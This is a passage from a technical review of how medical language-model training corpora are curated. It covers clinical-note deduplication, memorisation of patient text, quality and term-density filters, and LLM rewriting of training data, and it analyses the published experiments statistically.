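Landi and colleagues continued the pre-training of GatorTron and of ClinicalBERT, a smaller clinical encoder, on each version. The headline result is that deduplication lowered perplexity by 16%, but this figure compares scores on two different test texts:

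| Pre-training text | Test text | ClinicalBERT perplexity | GatorTron perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original notes | Original notes | 28.16 | 27.44 |
| Notes without any repeats | Original notes | 29.51 | 29.86 |
| Original notes | Notes without any repeats | 35.30 | 35.86 |

For ClinicalBERT, a perplexity of 29.51 is 16% lower than 35.30. But notes without repeats are harder for any model to predict, because the easy, familiar sentences are gone. When tested on the original notes, ClinicalBERT was 5% worse and GatorTron 9% worse if trained on deduplicated notes instead of the originals. When tested on notes without repeats, ClinicalBERT was 1.9% better with deduplicated training, and GatorTron was up to 2.75% worse. These perplexity results therefore give no clear reason to deduplicate, though they show that removing 41% of the training corpus does little damage.

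Because both models are encoders, Landi and colleagues could only approximate perplexity, by hiding the last token of each passage.

They next tested the models on hospital notes labelled by whether the patient was a current smoker, a past smoker, a non-smoker or unknown, with 398 notes for training and 104 for testing. They deduplicated these notes too, so the experiment separates the effect of deduplicating the pre-training text from the effect of deduplicating the text the model has to read. The scores are F1, averaged over five runs:

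| Model | Original task notes | Task notes without any repeats |
|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, no further pre-training | 0.592 | 0.466 |
| ClinicalBERT, further pre-trained on original notes | 0.604 | 0.463 |
| ClinicalBERT, further pre-trained without any repeats | 0.608 | 0.522 |
| GatorTron, no further pre-training | 0.648 | 0.437 |
| GatorTron, further pre-trained on original notes | 0.665 | 0.483 |
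| GatorTron, further pre-trained without any repeats | 0.654 | 0.376 |

When the task notes were left unchanged, the choice of pre-training text made almost no difference. Deduplicating the task notes, however, cut GatorTron's score from 0.648 to 0.437. The median note shrank from 634 words to 20, so the sentence about smoking had probably been deleted. It would be surprising if 97% of a typical discharge summary also appeared in other patients' notes. Some notes may have been in the collection twice, in which case the program deleted text that was not really repetitive.

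Removing only the repeats inside notes raised GatorTron's score from 0.648 to 0.673, but this 2.5-point gain is within the sampling error of about 4.7 points for 104 notes. Landi and colleagues report a larger gain of 14% for ClinicalBERT after the lighter deduplication of the task notes, based on a starting score of 0.529. Another of their tables gives the starting score as 0.592, with the same spread between runs. The scores for the separate smoking categories fit 0.592 much better, so two digits were probably swapped, which would make the real gain about 2%.

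The experiment is too small to settle whether hospitals should deduplicate notes before pre-training. Each run lasted 2,000 steps and used a sample of 40,000 notes, half for training and half for measuring perplexity. At the batch size and passage length used, each model trained on at most 33 million tokens, less than 2% of the full corpus. Both models had already been pre-trained on clinical text, so their results may partly reflect what they had learned from notes full of repeats. The only task had 104 test notes. The results suggest only that a short period of further training on deduplicated notes does no visible harm to a model already trained on clinical text.

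### Which copies to keep

The collapse on the smoking task shows that repeated text can be important. Steinkamp and colleagues regard copying as a sensible response to a badly designed record system, since some information stays true for years and clinicians need to see it in the latest note. A penicillin allergy might appear in forty notes because every doctor who treats the patient should know about it. But copying also spreads mistakes, and a wrong diagnosis copied into forty notes is no better supported than it was in the first.

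Landi and colleagues' strictest deduplication left the median MIMIC-III note with 10 words instead of 139. A decoder trained on such text would learn to write fragments. It is safer to delete every copy of repeated text that contains no patient information and keep one copy of the rest.

Cahoon and colleagues remove duplicated text from clinical notes with a program called TRACE. Epic, a widely used medical record system, logs which templates and earlier notes went into each new note, and TRACE matches those sources against the finished text. It deletes template passages of at least 50 characters and keeps only the first copy of anything a clinician copied. Where no log exists, TRACE treats a sentence or paragraph as a template if it appears in more than five patients' records, and as copied if it is repeated within a single patient's record.

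TRACE removed 47.3% of the text from the records of 1,000 Stanford patients. Two physicians read samples of the deleted passages without knowing their origin and judged 0.3–6.6% of the characters to be a clinician's own writing. Cahoon and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract facts, such as other illnesses, from the original and shortened records. The average F1 rose by 0.004 for liver-transplant patients and fell by 0.009 for obstetric patients, but both changes were within the margin of error. On MIMIC-III, which has no logs, TRACE removed 12% of the text, far less than the 41% that Landi and colleagues removed from their combined corpus.

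Removing whole notes is simpler than removing repeated passages but wastes more text. Cohen and colleagues compared keeping only each patient's latest note with dropping any note too similar to one already kept. The similarity rule kept 3,970 of 8,557 notes, against 1,247 for the latest-note rule, and gave a better fit on unseen notes than either the latest-note set or the full set. A hospital can also avoid some repetition when it collects the notes. *Building Patient Journeys in Hebrew* (2025) describes a clinical model whose developers took records from emergency rooms and internal medicine because clinics with returning patients copy more text between notes.

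### A matched-token test

Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?*, controlled for the amount of training in a more recent experiment, although their corpus was unusual. It contained 2.51 billion tokens that language models had generated from 167,034 published patient descriptions. Only 10.9% of the tokens were unique content. Most of the rest was repeated because the software was designed to attach the patient's description to every question and fact extracted from it, so each description appeared 42.8 times on average.

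They continued pre-training a clinical encoder on three versions of this corpus, each cut to 174 million words, and repeated each run three times. They then froze the encoder and trained a simple classifier on top of it to find disease names in two sets of human-labelled text.

| Pre-training text | F1 on NCBI-Disease | F1 on BC5CDR-Disease |
|---|---|---|
| Raw corpus | 0.672 | 0.603 |
| Without the copied descriptions | 0.688 | 0.616 |
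| Without any repeats | 0.701 | 0.617 |

Full deduplication raised the score by 0.029 on the first set and 0.014 on the second, and it also helped after shorter training. Lazem and Teahan had expected rare diseases to benefit most, since repetition favours patients with long, complicated descriptions, but they found no reliable gain for these diseases, and their score fell slightly on the second set.

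This is better evidence than the Landi experiments that repetition wastes a fixed training budget. But the raw corpus was 79% redundant, compared with about half for hospital notes, so a similar experiment on real notes would probably show a smaller gain. Deduplication did not necessarily improve the performance of medBERT.de, a German medical encoder. All three groups pre-trained encoders, while Cahoon and colleagues changed only the text given to an already trained decoder. The results may differ for decoder pre-training, which usually makes only one pass over the corpus.

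### Memorised patient text

For hospital notes, privacy may be a better reason to deduplicate than accuracy. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) showed in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that the rate at which a model reproduces a training passage rises faster than the number of copies. On this evidence, a model is more than ten times as likely to reproduce a passage that occurs ten times as one that occurs once. Copying text forward from earlier notes creates this kind of repetition for the sickest patients, who have the most notes.

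Medical decoders memorise some of the clinical notes they are trained on. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 50 tokens of a training document and measured the share of the continuation that matched the original in runs of at least 30 tokens. On MIMIC-III, the share was 15.32% for Me-LLaMA, whose training included those notes, and 0.10% for Llama 2. Me-LLaMA had 13 billion parameters and Llama 2 had 7 billion, and larger models memorise more, but size cannot explain most of a gap this wide. On research papers, Meditron's share was 0.25%.

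Reproducing training text is not always harmful. In a sample of 800 passages that Meditron had reproduced, 118 gave information about drugs, such as how to take them, while 192 were copies of the same disclaimer from the website WikiDoc. Deduplication would have removed most copies of the disclaimer from the training text without losing useful content.

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested what an attacker could learn about a particular patient. They continued pre-training Qwen3.5-9B, a general decoder, on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 patients, about 14 per patient. All the patients had at least one sensitive diagnosis, so the experiment is a bad case for privacy.

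When the prompt contained only facts such as age, occupation and marital status, the model revealed sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. When the prompt contained the details of an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and clinic), 95.9% of the notes the model wrote included text copied from that patient's record, on average from 2.81 different notes. The model's output also distinguished patients who had had an abortion from those who had not, with a score of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the score for HIV was 0.82.

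Templates accounted for 36% of the copied tokens, so counting every match as a leak overstates the danger. Ronaghi and colleagues did not train a second model on deduplicated notes, so their experiment does not measure how much deduplication would help. Deduplication would probably reduce verbatim copying, as it did for Lee and colleagues. But keeping one copy of each passage still leaves every diagnosis in the corpus, often in several wordings that exact matching cannot connect. Lee and colleagues warn that deduplication does not make medical records safe to train on.

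## Scoring documents for quality and density

After deduplication, a medical corpus still contains text of very uneven value. Trial reports, hospital press releases and paragraphs thanking funders all remain, and training uses as much compute on a token from one as on a token from another. To favour the better text, developers score every document or paragraph, then drop the low scorers or repeat the high ones. Some base the score on the journal that published a paper. Others have a model rate how useful the text would be for teaching, or measure the share of the text made up of medical terms.

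### Journal standing

Journal rankings are the easiest of these signals to use, because they already exist. *Biomed-Enriched* (Touchent, Godey and de la Clergerie, 2025) reports that Meditron's developers combined journal reputation with subject headings, publication type, age and number of citations to score each article from 0 to 1. They then removed low-scoring articles and gave high-scoring ones more weight. The developers of Galactica, a model for scientific text, excluded papers from journals with a low impact factor.

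Laï-king and Paroubek (2024), in *Pre-training data selection for biomedical domain adaptation using journal impact metrics*, tested whether selecting text by journal impact helps, which no earlier study they knew of had done. They collected the English abstracts in PubMed up to January 2024 that had a journal identifier, 15.9 billion tokens in all, and looked up each journal's h-index and SJR. The h-index is the largest number $h$ such that $h$ of the journal's papers have at least $h$ citations each. The SJR also counts citations, but gives more weight to those from prestigious journals.

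They then continued pre-training BERT on nine subsets of the abstracts. Every run lasted as long as one pass over the full collection, so a run on half of the abstracts went through them twice and a run on a quarter went through them four times. The scores are averages on BLURB, excluding sentence similarity and one other task type whose published results they could not reproduce. BERT scored 75.89 before the extra training.

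| Abstracts | A quarter of the collection | Half of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.56 | 78.55 |
| Top by h-index | 78.25 | 78.64 |
| Middle by h-index | 78.59 | 78.53 |
| Top by SJR | 78.53 | 78.46 |
| Middle by SJR | 78.41 | – |

The best model used the top half by h-index and beat the model using the random half by 0.09 points. The top quarter by h-index gave the worst result. On average, the seven models with journal-selected text scored 78.49, slightly below the two with random text. PubMedQA could not have shown a difference, because every model, including the original BERT, scored about 55%, the score for always answering "yes".

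Journal standing made no difference here because it describes the journal rather than the abstract, and abstracts in modest journals use much the same vocabulary and structure as those in famous ones. The SJR also separates papers poorly at the lower end, since more than a quarter of the abstracts had a value of zero. Selecting by citations may also shift the mix of topics, because some fields cite far more than others.

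Laï-king and Paroubek trained only encoders, and only on abstracts. They suggest repeating the test on full papers, where each document has more influence. They also did not test the other parts of Meditron's score. Publication type seems the most promising of these, since it distinguishes a clinical guideline from a letter to the editor in the same journal.

### Educational quality

An educational-quality score rates how much a text would help someone learn the subject. The method became popular with FineWeb-Edu, whose developers had Llama 3 70B rate 500,000 web pages, trained a small model on those ratings to score the whole collection, and kept only pages that scored at least 3. This removed 92% of the collection, but models trained on the remainder scored higher on MMLU and two sets of science questions than models trained on the full set.

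Touchent and colleagues applied the method to individual paragraphs of medical papers. Whatever a paper's overall quality, its paragraphs can range from funding details to an excellent description of a patient. They split about 4.5 million full papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central into 133 million paragraphs of at least 64 tokens. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 400,000 of the paragraphs, and a small encoder trained on those labels labelled the rest, as in other label-and-distil pipelines. Each paragraph received a type (clinical case, study, review or other), a domain (clinical, biomedical or other), a language and an educational-quality score from 1 to 5.

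The prompt builds the score one point at a time. A paragraph earns one point for containing basic biomedical information and another for covering something relevant to biomedical education, even superficially. It earns a third if it is coherent and introduces concepts from a college course. A fourth is for the clarity and focus of a textbook chapter, and a fifth is for thorough reasoning that is easy to follow. The small encoder's scores differed from Llama's by about half a point on average (a mean squared error of 0.245).

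This rubric favours text written for students. It lists concepts "too complex for introductory students" among the limitations of a text that scores 3, so a terse specialist passage can lose marks for being specialised. Llama and the encoder gave 75.3% of biomedical paragraphs a 4, but only 44.0% of clinical ones. The rubric also has no check for accuracy, so a fluent, well-organised paragraph with the wrong dose could score 4 or 5.

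Most of the corpus scored well, with a median paragraph score of 4 and a mean of 3.48. The share scoring 4 was 86.9% for review paragraphs, 78.7% for study paragraphs, 57.0% for clinical cases and only 2.1% for the "other" domain, which covers funding, policy and general news. A threshold of 3 therefore removes mostly administrative text from medical papers. The same threshold removed nearly all of an ordinary web crawl, so filtering has much less room to improve the corpus here.

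### The Biomed-Enriched experiment

To test their labels, Touchent and colleagues trained seven models from the same starting point, an intermediate version of OLMo2-7B, an open general decoder. They chose a version from before the last stage of its general training, so that its own developers' later work on knowledge-heavy text would not hide the effect of the medical text. Each model trained on 33.6 billion tokens, and only the text differed:

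- The raw corpus was the full collection of papers after the extraction described above.
- The educational version kept every article but removed paragraphs that scored below 3.
- The clinical version repeated articles with mostly clinical content ten times.
- The clinical-case version repeated articles with at least one clinical-case paragraph ten times.
- The prefix version put each paragraph's labels in front of it.
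- The French version repeated articles containing French text ten times.
- The combined version used the filter, all the repetition and the prefixes together.

The last column of the table averages nine tests: MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the six medical parts of MMLU, of which only Professional Medicine appears separately.

| Training text | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | Professional Medicine | Average of nine |
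|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.33 | 41.14 | 75.60 | 59.93 | 59.09 |
| Raw corpus | 44.85 | 41.91 | 76.40 | 59.93 | 60.41 |
| Educational filter | 45.64 | 43.08 | 77.00 | 58.82 | 60.29 |
| Clinical articles repeated | 41.95 | 39.35 | 76.60 | 63.97 | 58.70 |
| Clinical-case articles repeated | 42.11 | 39.52 | 76.60 | 62.87 | 59.81 |
| Labels as prefixes | 45.72 | 41.76 | 77.80 | 61.76 | 60.07 |
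| Everything combined | 47.21 | 42.79 | 76.60 | 61.40 | 61.08 |

The educational filter alone left the average slightly lower, at 60.29 against 60.41. The combined version raised it by 0.67 points. The standard error of each average is about 1.1 points, so by Wang's rule a gap must be at least 2.1 points to be convincing. No version differs from the raw corpus by that much. Training on 33.6 billion tokens of raw papers raised the average by 1.3 points, which is also below the threshold.

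The nine-test average gives the 100 questions on genetics the same weight as the 4,183 on MedMCQA. Weighting all 7,045 questions equally makes curation look better. The educational model then answers 55 more questions correctly than the raw model (0.8 points), and the combined model answers 75 more (1.1 points). The combined model's gain is just below the threshold of about 1.2 points for a set of this size. The filter's best single result was on MedMCQA, where it added 49 correct answers, or 1.2 points, against a threshold of 1.5. These results are consistent with either a small benefit from the filter or none.

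### Repeating clinical articles

Touchent and colleagues most emphasise the gain on Professional Medicine, where repeating clinical articles raised the score from 59.93 to 63.97. Their 2025 abstract calls this gain 5%, while the later version of *Biomed-Enriched* (Touchent, Godey and Villemonte de la Clergerie, 2026) gives it as 4 points. The model answered 174 of 272 questions correctly instead of 163. When only totals are available, a gain must be at least 6 points to be convincing, and this one is well short of that.

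The same model's losses involve more questions and are easier to believe. On MedQA it answered 534 questions correctly instead of 571, a drop of 2.9 points against a threshold of 2.7. On MedMCQA it answered 1,646 correctly instead of 1,753, a drop of 2.6 points against a threshold of 1.5. Both scores were below the starting model's, so this medical training made the model worse at two medical exams.

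The gain on Professional Medicine is hard to reconcile with the loss on MedQA, because both tests draw on US licensing exams and describe patients in much the same way. If the clinical articles had improved the model's clinical reasoning, its MedQA score should have risen too. Touchent and colleagues do attribute the gain to better clinical reasoning, and they point out that it appeared early in training and lasted. But a chance advantage on Professional Medicine's 272 questions can also last, because successive versions of one model tend to get the same questions right.

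With a fixed training budget, every extra copy of a clinical article replaces another paper, and a model learns less from repeated wording than from varied wording. That may explain the losses on the two broad exams, although the combined model was also trained on repeated clinical articles and had the highest MedQA score. Each version was trained only once, so it is impossible to tell whether the filter offset the harm from repetition or the difference came from variation between runs.

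About 98% of the papers are in English. The French version repeats the French ones, which raised its score on FrenchMedMCQA, a French medical exam, to 40.5%, about two points above the comparison models. Adding labels as prefixes helped little, with the largest gains being 1.8 points on Professional Medicine (5 of 272 questions) and 1.4 points on PubMedQA (7 of 500). Similarly, broad topic labels and coarse quality scores did not help as prefixes in the experiments on general web text.

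### The claim of needing a third of the tokens

Touchent and colleagues also tracked scores during training and report that the combined version matched the raw corpus's performance with about a third of the tokens. If that holds, a developer could cut training costs by about two-thirds, which in this experiment would mean training on about 22 billion fewer tokens.

The evidence for the saving is weak because the learning curves are nearly flat. The raw model gained only 1.3 points over its whole run of 33.6 billion tokens, and on MedQA it lost half a point. Random variation between checkpoints can easily produce a half-point lead, which on such a flat curve looks like a lead of many billions of tokens. Rathi and Radford's compute ratios are large for the same reason. The saving also leaves out the work of labelling 133 million paragraphs, though a developer who reuses the published labels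 does not have to repeat it.

For encoders, Touchent and colleagues report in the 2026 version that their best recipe averaged an F1 of 77.3% on 11 tasks, against 77.1% for BioClinical-ModernBERT, while using 2.5 times fewer tokens and only public data. The comparison is useful to hospitals without access to private notes, but it does not isolate the effect of the scores because the two encoders were trained on different sources.

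*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) later used the same data to continue pre-training ModernBERT, a recent general encoder, on two medical mixes. With standard masked training, the model trained on a 10-billion-token mix averaged 77.3 on 11 tasks, up from 74.9 for the original ModernBERT. Four-fifths of this mix came from Biomed-Enriched, with clinical-case paragraphs repeated 100 times and other clinical documents ten times. The model trained on a 50-billion-token mix, which contained instruction data, hospital notes and papers that had passed the educational filter, averaged 77.7. BioClinical-ModernBERT, which trained on 53 billion tokens, averaged 77.0. Heavy repetition evidently did not harm the smaller encoder much, unlike the decoder. But the study included no encoder trained on the papers without filtering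 or repetition, so, as in the earlier study, the gain from curation remains unknown.

### Medical-term density

An educational score says little about how technical a text is. A patient leaflet can explain diabetes very well while using few medical words. Medical-term density measures this directly as the share of a document's characters that belong to medical terms:

$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{characters in medical terms}}{\text{all characters}}$$

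The sentence "The patient takes warfarin for atrial fibrillation." has 51 characters, of which 27 belong to "warfarin" and "atrial fibrillation", so its density is 0.53. "Always talk to your doctor first" has a density of zero.

Earlier developers used fixed word lists to score documents. *Towards Building Multilingual Language Model for Medicine* (2024) counted the distinct medical keywords in each piece of web text, measured the share of the text they took up, and kept text that passed a threshold on both. Word lists are fast to use, but they miss terms and spellings that are not on them.

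Huang and colleagues replaced the list with a model. They had a large Qwen model mark eight kinds of medical term in about 300,000 French documents and then review its own work. The eight kinds were diseases, drugs, body parts, procedures, molecules such as genes and proteins, devices, vital functions, and organisms such as bacteria. Fine-tuning GLiNER2, a small model that finds names in text, on these annotations raised its F1 from 0.48 to 0.69 on held-out documents.

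They counted characters because an encoder learns by predicting hidden tokens, and long medical words split into several tokens. The French words "sang" (blood) and "œsophagogastroduodénoscopie" (an examination of the upper gut with a camera) each count as one word, but the first is one token and the second is five. A word count therefore underestimates how many medical tokens an encoder can learn from in a document full of long medical words.

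The measure has gaps. The instructions to the large model exclude bare numbers, ages and durations, so the figures in a dosing table lower its density. "Fever" and "no fever" contain the same medical term, and a false claim about a vaccine can be as dense as a true one. To save compute, Huang and colleagues scored only the middle 512 tokens of each document, which skips menus and footers but bases a long guideline's score on a small part of its text.

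Scoring 21 million documents took about 92 GPU hours for density and 8 for educational quality. Generating the large model's labels took roughly another 100 GPU hours for each measure.

To compare educational quality with density, Huang and colleagues wrote their own educational rubric, scored from 0 to 5 and aimed at medical students and clinicians instead of college students. Its third point already rewards precise medical terminology, so the two scores overlap. The rubric's instructions exclude whether claims are true from the score. Density rises with educational quality on average, but documents that score 4 or 5 still vary widely in density.

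### Density against educational quality in encoders

Huang and colleagues then compared these filters in their matched-token experiment, with 20 billion tokens per encoder. The raw corpus was French medical web text that had already undergone general cleaning. They also tested a topic filter, which kept five kinds of biomedical and clinical text, such as guidelines, case descriptions and drug information, and dropped material such as advertising and wellness pages. They included two existing French corpora for comparison: NACHOS, which other researchers collected by hand from medical sources, and a machine translation of PubMed abstracts.

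They combined scores from the seven DrBenchmark tasks in two ways. Min-Max rescales each task's scores so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100, then averages them across tasks. Win probability is based on comparing two models at a time on a single task, where the model with the higher F1 wins.

| Training text | Words | Min-Max | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw medical web text | 7.2 billion | 45.0 | 45.5 |
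| Educational quality at least 2 | 4.7 billion | 47.5 | 31.2 |
| Educational quality at least 4 | 1.6 billion | 59.2 | 40.3 |
| Biomedical and clinical topics only | 1.2 billion | 63.6 | 50.6 |
| Density at least 0.1 | 2.5 billion | 78.3 | 66.2 |
| Density at least 0.2 | 0.8 billion | 71.3 | 58.4 |
| Educational quality at least 4 and density at least 0.1 | 0.9 billion | 81.3 | 68.8 |
| NACHOS | 1.3 billion | 45.6 | 40.3 |
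| Translated PubMed abstracts | 5.2 billion | 38.4 | 32.5 |

Neither number is an accuracy. The comparison has 12 models, including three further combinations of filters, so each model plays 11 rivals on seven tasks, or 77 contests. A win probability of 45.5 means that the model won 35 of them. The 12 win probabilities must average 50, so if Huang and colleagues had included more weak models, the strong ones would have scored higher without being any better. Min-Max also depends on the set of models.

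Win probability also ignores the size of each win. On all seven tasks, the model trained on text with a density of at least 0.1 scored higher than the one trained on text with an educational score of at least 4, but the average gap was 0.6 points of F1. Three of the gaps were below 0.1 points, and the largest was 1.9.

The two summary scores give opposite results for strict educational filtering. Compared with raw text, it raised the Min-Max score from 45.0 to 59.2 but lowered the win probability from 45.5 to 40.3. Most of the difference comes from DIAMED, a task in which the model assigns clinical cases to diagnostic categories. Strict filtering raised F1 on DIAMED from 56.7 to 65.6 but gave worse results than raw text on four of the other six tasks. Min-Max takes the size of the DIAMED gain into account, whereas win probability counts it as a single comparison.

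DIAMED also accounts for most of the gain from combining the two filters. The average F1 over the seven tasks rose from 64.6 with raw text to 66.7 with both filters. The gain was 12.0 points on DIAMED and averaged 0.4 points on the other six tasks. Raw text gave the best result of any corpus on one task, finding medical terms in drug leaflets.

The evidence for density filtering is stronger than any single pair of rows suggests. Huang and colleagues used it in five of their corpora, with two thresholds and sometimes in combination with other filters, and the five models trained on those corpora had the five highest win probabilities. Each corpus had only one pre-training run, but chance alone is unlikely to have produced that ranking. The evidence that adding the educational filter improves on density alone is much weaker, since the combination won 53 contests and density alone won 51.

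A density threshold of 0.2 gave worse results than one of 0.1. It keeps only about 9% of the medical web pages, against about 31% for 0.1, so training the encoder on 20 billion tokens repeats the smaller corpus more often. Assuming roughly 1.4 tokens per word, training made about 19 passes over the text with a density of at least 0.2, about 15 over the text that passed both filters and two over the raw text. Up to a point, repeating good text worked better for these encoders than one or two passes over more varied text.

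### Why the densest corpus did not win

NACHOS has nearly twice the medical term density of the filtered web text, yet it won only 31 of its 77 contests, fewer than unfiltered web pages did. This suggests that an encoder needs more than medical terms. Huang and colleagues' averages for each corpus may explain the result. FineMed is their full collection of French medical text from web pages, PDFs and Wikipedia, and the filtered version is the part that passed both filters.

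| Corpus | Words | Median length in words | Educational quality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineMed | 19.2 billion | 369 | 2.09 | 0.079 |
| FineMed, filtered | 3.8 billion | 665 | 4.37 | 0.198 |
| NACHOS | 1.3 billion | 11 | 1.32 | 0.374 |
| Translated PubMed abstracts | 5.3 billion | 243 | 4.10 | 0.199 |

Half of the documents in NACHOS have 11 words or fewer. A short line, such as the name of a drug and its ingredient, can have a very high density because almost every word is a medical term, but it gives an encoder few surrounding words from which to predict a hidden one. The encoder learns that the terms exist but little about how doctors use them. The low educational score fits this explanation, since a fragment explains little. The mean density of 0.374 may also overstate the density of the corpus as a whole, because it gives an 11-word line as much weight as a long article.

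Length and the two scores are still not enough to predict the result. The machine-translated PubMed abstracts have almost the same average density and educational quality as the filtered web text, and a reasonable length, but they gave the second-lowest win probability of the 12. Huang and colleagues attribute the success of web text to its variety, which includes guidelines, leaflets, case reports and forum posts. The PubMed abstracts are all written in one style, which differs from that of French hospital documents. The two scores rate one document at a time, so they do not measure how similar the documents are to each other.

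The translated corpus may still be useful. Its developers trained an encoder on it, with a vocabulary built for the purpose, and that encoder later came second among the 11 finished models that Huang and colleagues compared. The corpus may have needed a longer training run or a different design.

### Different filters for encoders and decoders

Huang and colleagues attribute their result to how encoders are trained. An encoder learns only from the hidden tokens, which made up 30% of the text in these experiments. A dense text has more medical words among its hidden tokens than a clear explanation for students, where most are ordinary words. The researchers argue that a decoder benefits more from the coherent, textbook-like prose that gets a high educational score, and developers of general decoders have had good results with filters based on such scores.

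The choice of tests may affect the results as much as the training method does. Five of the seven DrBenchmark tasks consist of marking terms in text, which depends on recognising medical vocabulary. The exam questions in MedQA and MedMCQA require facts and reasoning, which explanatory text may teach better, so an encoder tested on them might need educational text too.

*EuroBERT* (2025), a family of general European encoders, supports this reading. Using text from the highest educational category in the last phase of pre-training did not improve results on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, or on MIRACL, a search test. When the developers applied their quality filter to the test texts, it rejected nearly all of XNLI and much of MIRACL, so the encoder had been trained on prose unlike the text it was tested on. Hospital notes also differ greatly from textbook prose,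 so a strict educational filter could remove the training text most like them.

For decoders, the evidence that density is the wrong filter is mixed. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLMs via High-Knowledge Data Selection*, scored general text by how many knowledge terms it contained, using a list of 5 million terms from Wikipedia and research papers. They combined density with coverage, the share of the whole list that a document mentions:

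$$\text{score} = d \cdot \ln(c + 1), \qquad d = \frac{\text{terms in the text}}{\text{tokens in the text}}, \qquad c = \frac{\text{different terms in the text}}{5\text{ million}}$$

Coverage is tiny for any real document. A text with 200 different terms has $c = 0.00004$, and at that size $\ln(c+1)$ is almost equal to $c$. The score is therefore roughly proportional to density multiplied by the number of different terms. Of two equally dense documents, the one with twice as many different terms gets about twice the score, so the formula ranks short fragments like those in NACHOS at the bottom.

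Duan and colleagues trained a decoder with 1.1 billion parameters from scratch on 20 billion tokens of English and Chinese, three times for each selection method. The average test score was 35.07 with the combined quality and density score and 32.49 with random text, a gap about ten times the larger of the two standard deviations between runs. Selecting the densest documents alone did worse than the combined score, and on tests of general understanding it also did worse than random text, by 3.8 points in English and 4.3 in Chinese. Selecting the text with the lowest perplexity, meaning the text another model could predict most easily, averaged 29.41, also below random text.

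A decoder can therefore benefit from term-rich text if the selection also favours documents that cover many different terms. But Duan and colleagues worked with general knowledge, and their tests included no hospital notes, and no medical exams beyond the medical parts of general benchmarks. Huang and colleagues left decoders for future work, and Touchent and colleagues did not try a density filter. A direct test would continue pre-training three copies of one general decoder on equal amounts of medical text, chosen by density, by educational quality and at random respectively, then compare them on MedQA and on a task that uses real clinical notes.

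## Rewriting domain text with a language model

A filter that works on whole documents can only keep or drop each one. If a patient forum thread contains a good description of a rare disease among greetings and jokes, the developer has to take all of it or lose the description. Rephrasing avoids this choice by having a language model rewrite each document before another model trains on it, keeping the medical content and leaving out the rest. The rewriting model can also repair words that text recognition damaged and put facts into new wording, which models in the biography experiments needed before they could answer questions about what they had stored. Unlike the filter, however, it can change what the text claims.

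### Filtering and rewriting compared on code

The cleanest comparison of the two methods uses code. Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, continued the pre-training of Llama 3.1 8B, a general decoder, on about 50 billion tokens per run. Code made up 16% of the tokens, and the rest were general text in several languages. Only the code differed between runs. The raw corpus was 41 million Python samples from a public collection.

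The code went through two filters before it was rewritten. The first removed the 9.7% of samples that did not compile. The second removed about a third of the rest, which scored below 7 out of 10 on pylint, a program that checks coding style. Together, the filters raised the score on HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming problems, by 1 to 2 points.

Llama 3.3 70B then rewrote the remaining code in two steps. The first standardised names, added comments and divided the code into clear functions, which raised the score by another 7 to 9 points. The second made each sample run on its own, replaced slow algorithms and turned trivial samples into useful examples, which added 5 to 6 more. Wang estimates that a gap on a test of this size must be at least 8 points to be convincing. The two rewriting steps together gained well over that, while filtering gained well under it.

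The team also had the 70-billion-parameter model score every sample for quality and removed those with low scores. This improved on the simpler filters by less than a point. Rewriting the samples took only 1.22 times as much compute as scoring them.

A model trained on the finished corpus, SwallowCode, scored 17.0 points higher on HumanEval than one trained on Stack-Edu, a collection of code selected by a score for educational quality. The lead was 10.3 points in a shorter run that started from a different model, Qwen2-7B.

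Fujii and colleagues used the same approach on the FineMath corpus. Llama removed page headers and timestamps, restored missing context and wrote out the steps of each solution. Replacing FineMath with the rewritten corpus, SwallowMath, raised the score by 12.4 points on GSM8K and by 7.6 on MATH, although mathematics made up less than 5% of the training text. Each model trained on about 2.4 billion tokens of mathematics, which covered all of SwallowMath's 2.3 billion tokens but only a quarter of FineMath's 9.6 billion. Some of the gain probably comes from fitting more source pages into the same number of tokens.

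Some of the improvement may also come from the rewriting model's own knowledge. When Llama replaces a slow algorithm or fills in a missing step, it adds content that was not in the source. These experiments can't separate the effect of that added content from the benefit of cleaner text. Such additions do little harm in code, where a developer can run the result to see whether it works, but there is no comparable test for a rewritten paragraph about a drug.

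The first rewriting step lowered one score, by about 10 points on MBPP, another programming test. MBPP's tests call functions by unusual names, and the model had learned to use standard ones, so the tests could not find its functions. The team therefore left MBPP out of the evaluation. Medicine has a similar problem, because hospital notes are full of local abbreviations, and a corpus rewritten in one style would not prepare a model for them.

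### How to rewrite, and how much

The broadest comparison of rewriting methods uses general web text. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained 1.2-billion-parameter decoders from scratch on 21 billion tokens each. In the standard setting, half the tokens came from web pages with high educational-quality scores and half from rewritten versions of such pages. Training on high-scoring pages alone gave an average of 11.82 across 12 general tests, and training on DCLM, the best unrewritten corpus, gave 13.77.

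The choice of instruction had a large effect. Having a small model rewrite pages in the style of Wikipedia gave an average score of 13.14 across 12 tests, below DCLM. Tutorials gave 14.30, tables followed by a question gave 14.83, and mathematical word problems gave 15.31. Part of the gain may come from training text that looks like the tests. With a better rewriting model, the table format beat DCLM by 18.7 points on SQuAD v2, a test of questions about short passages, which adds about 1.6 points to the average. The rewritten formats did worse than DCLM on two tests of everyday common sense.

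A larger rewriting model did not help much. With the word-problem instruction, Google's Gemma 3 gave 13.80 at 270 million parameters, 15.31 at 1 billion and 14.76 at 27 billion. Variety in the output seems to matter more. Niklaus and colleagues checked 10,000 outputs from each of several small models and found that 7,619 of Qwen 3's began with the same word. SmolLM2 produced 1,897 different openings and was the best rewriting model overall, although only 68% of its outputs in a smaller sample contained a complete solution.

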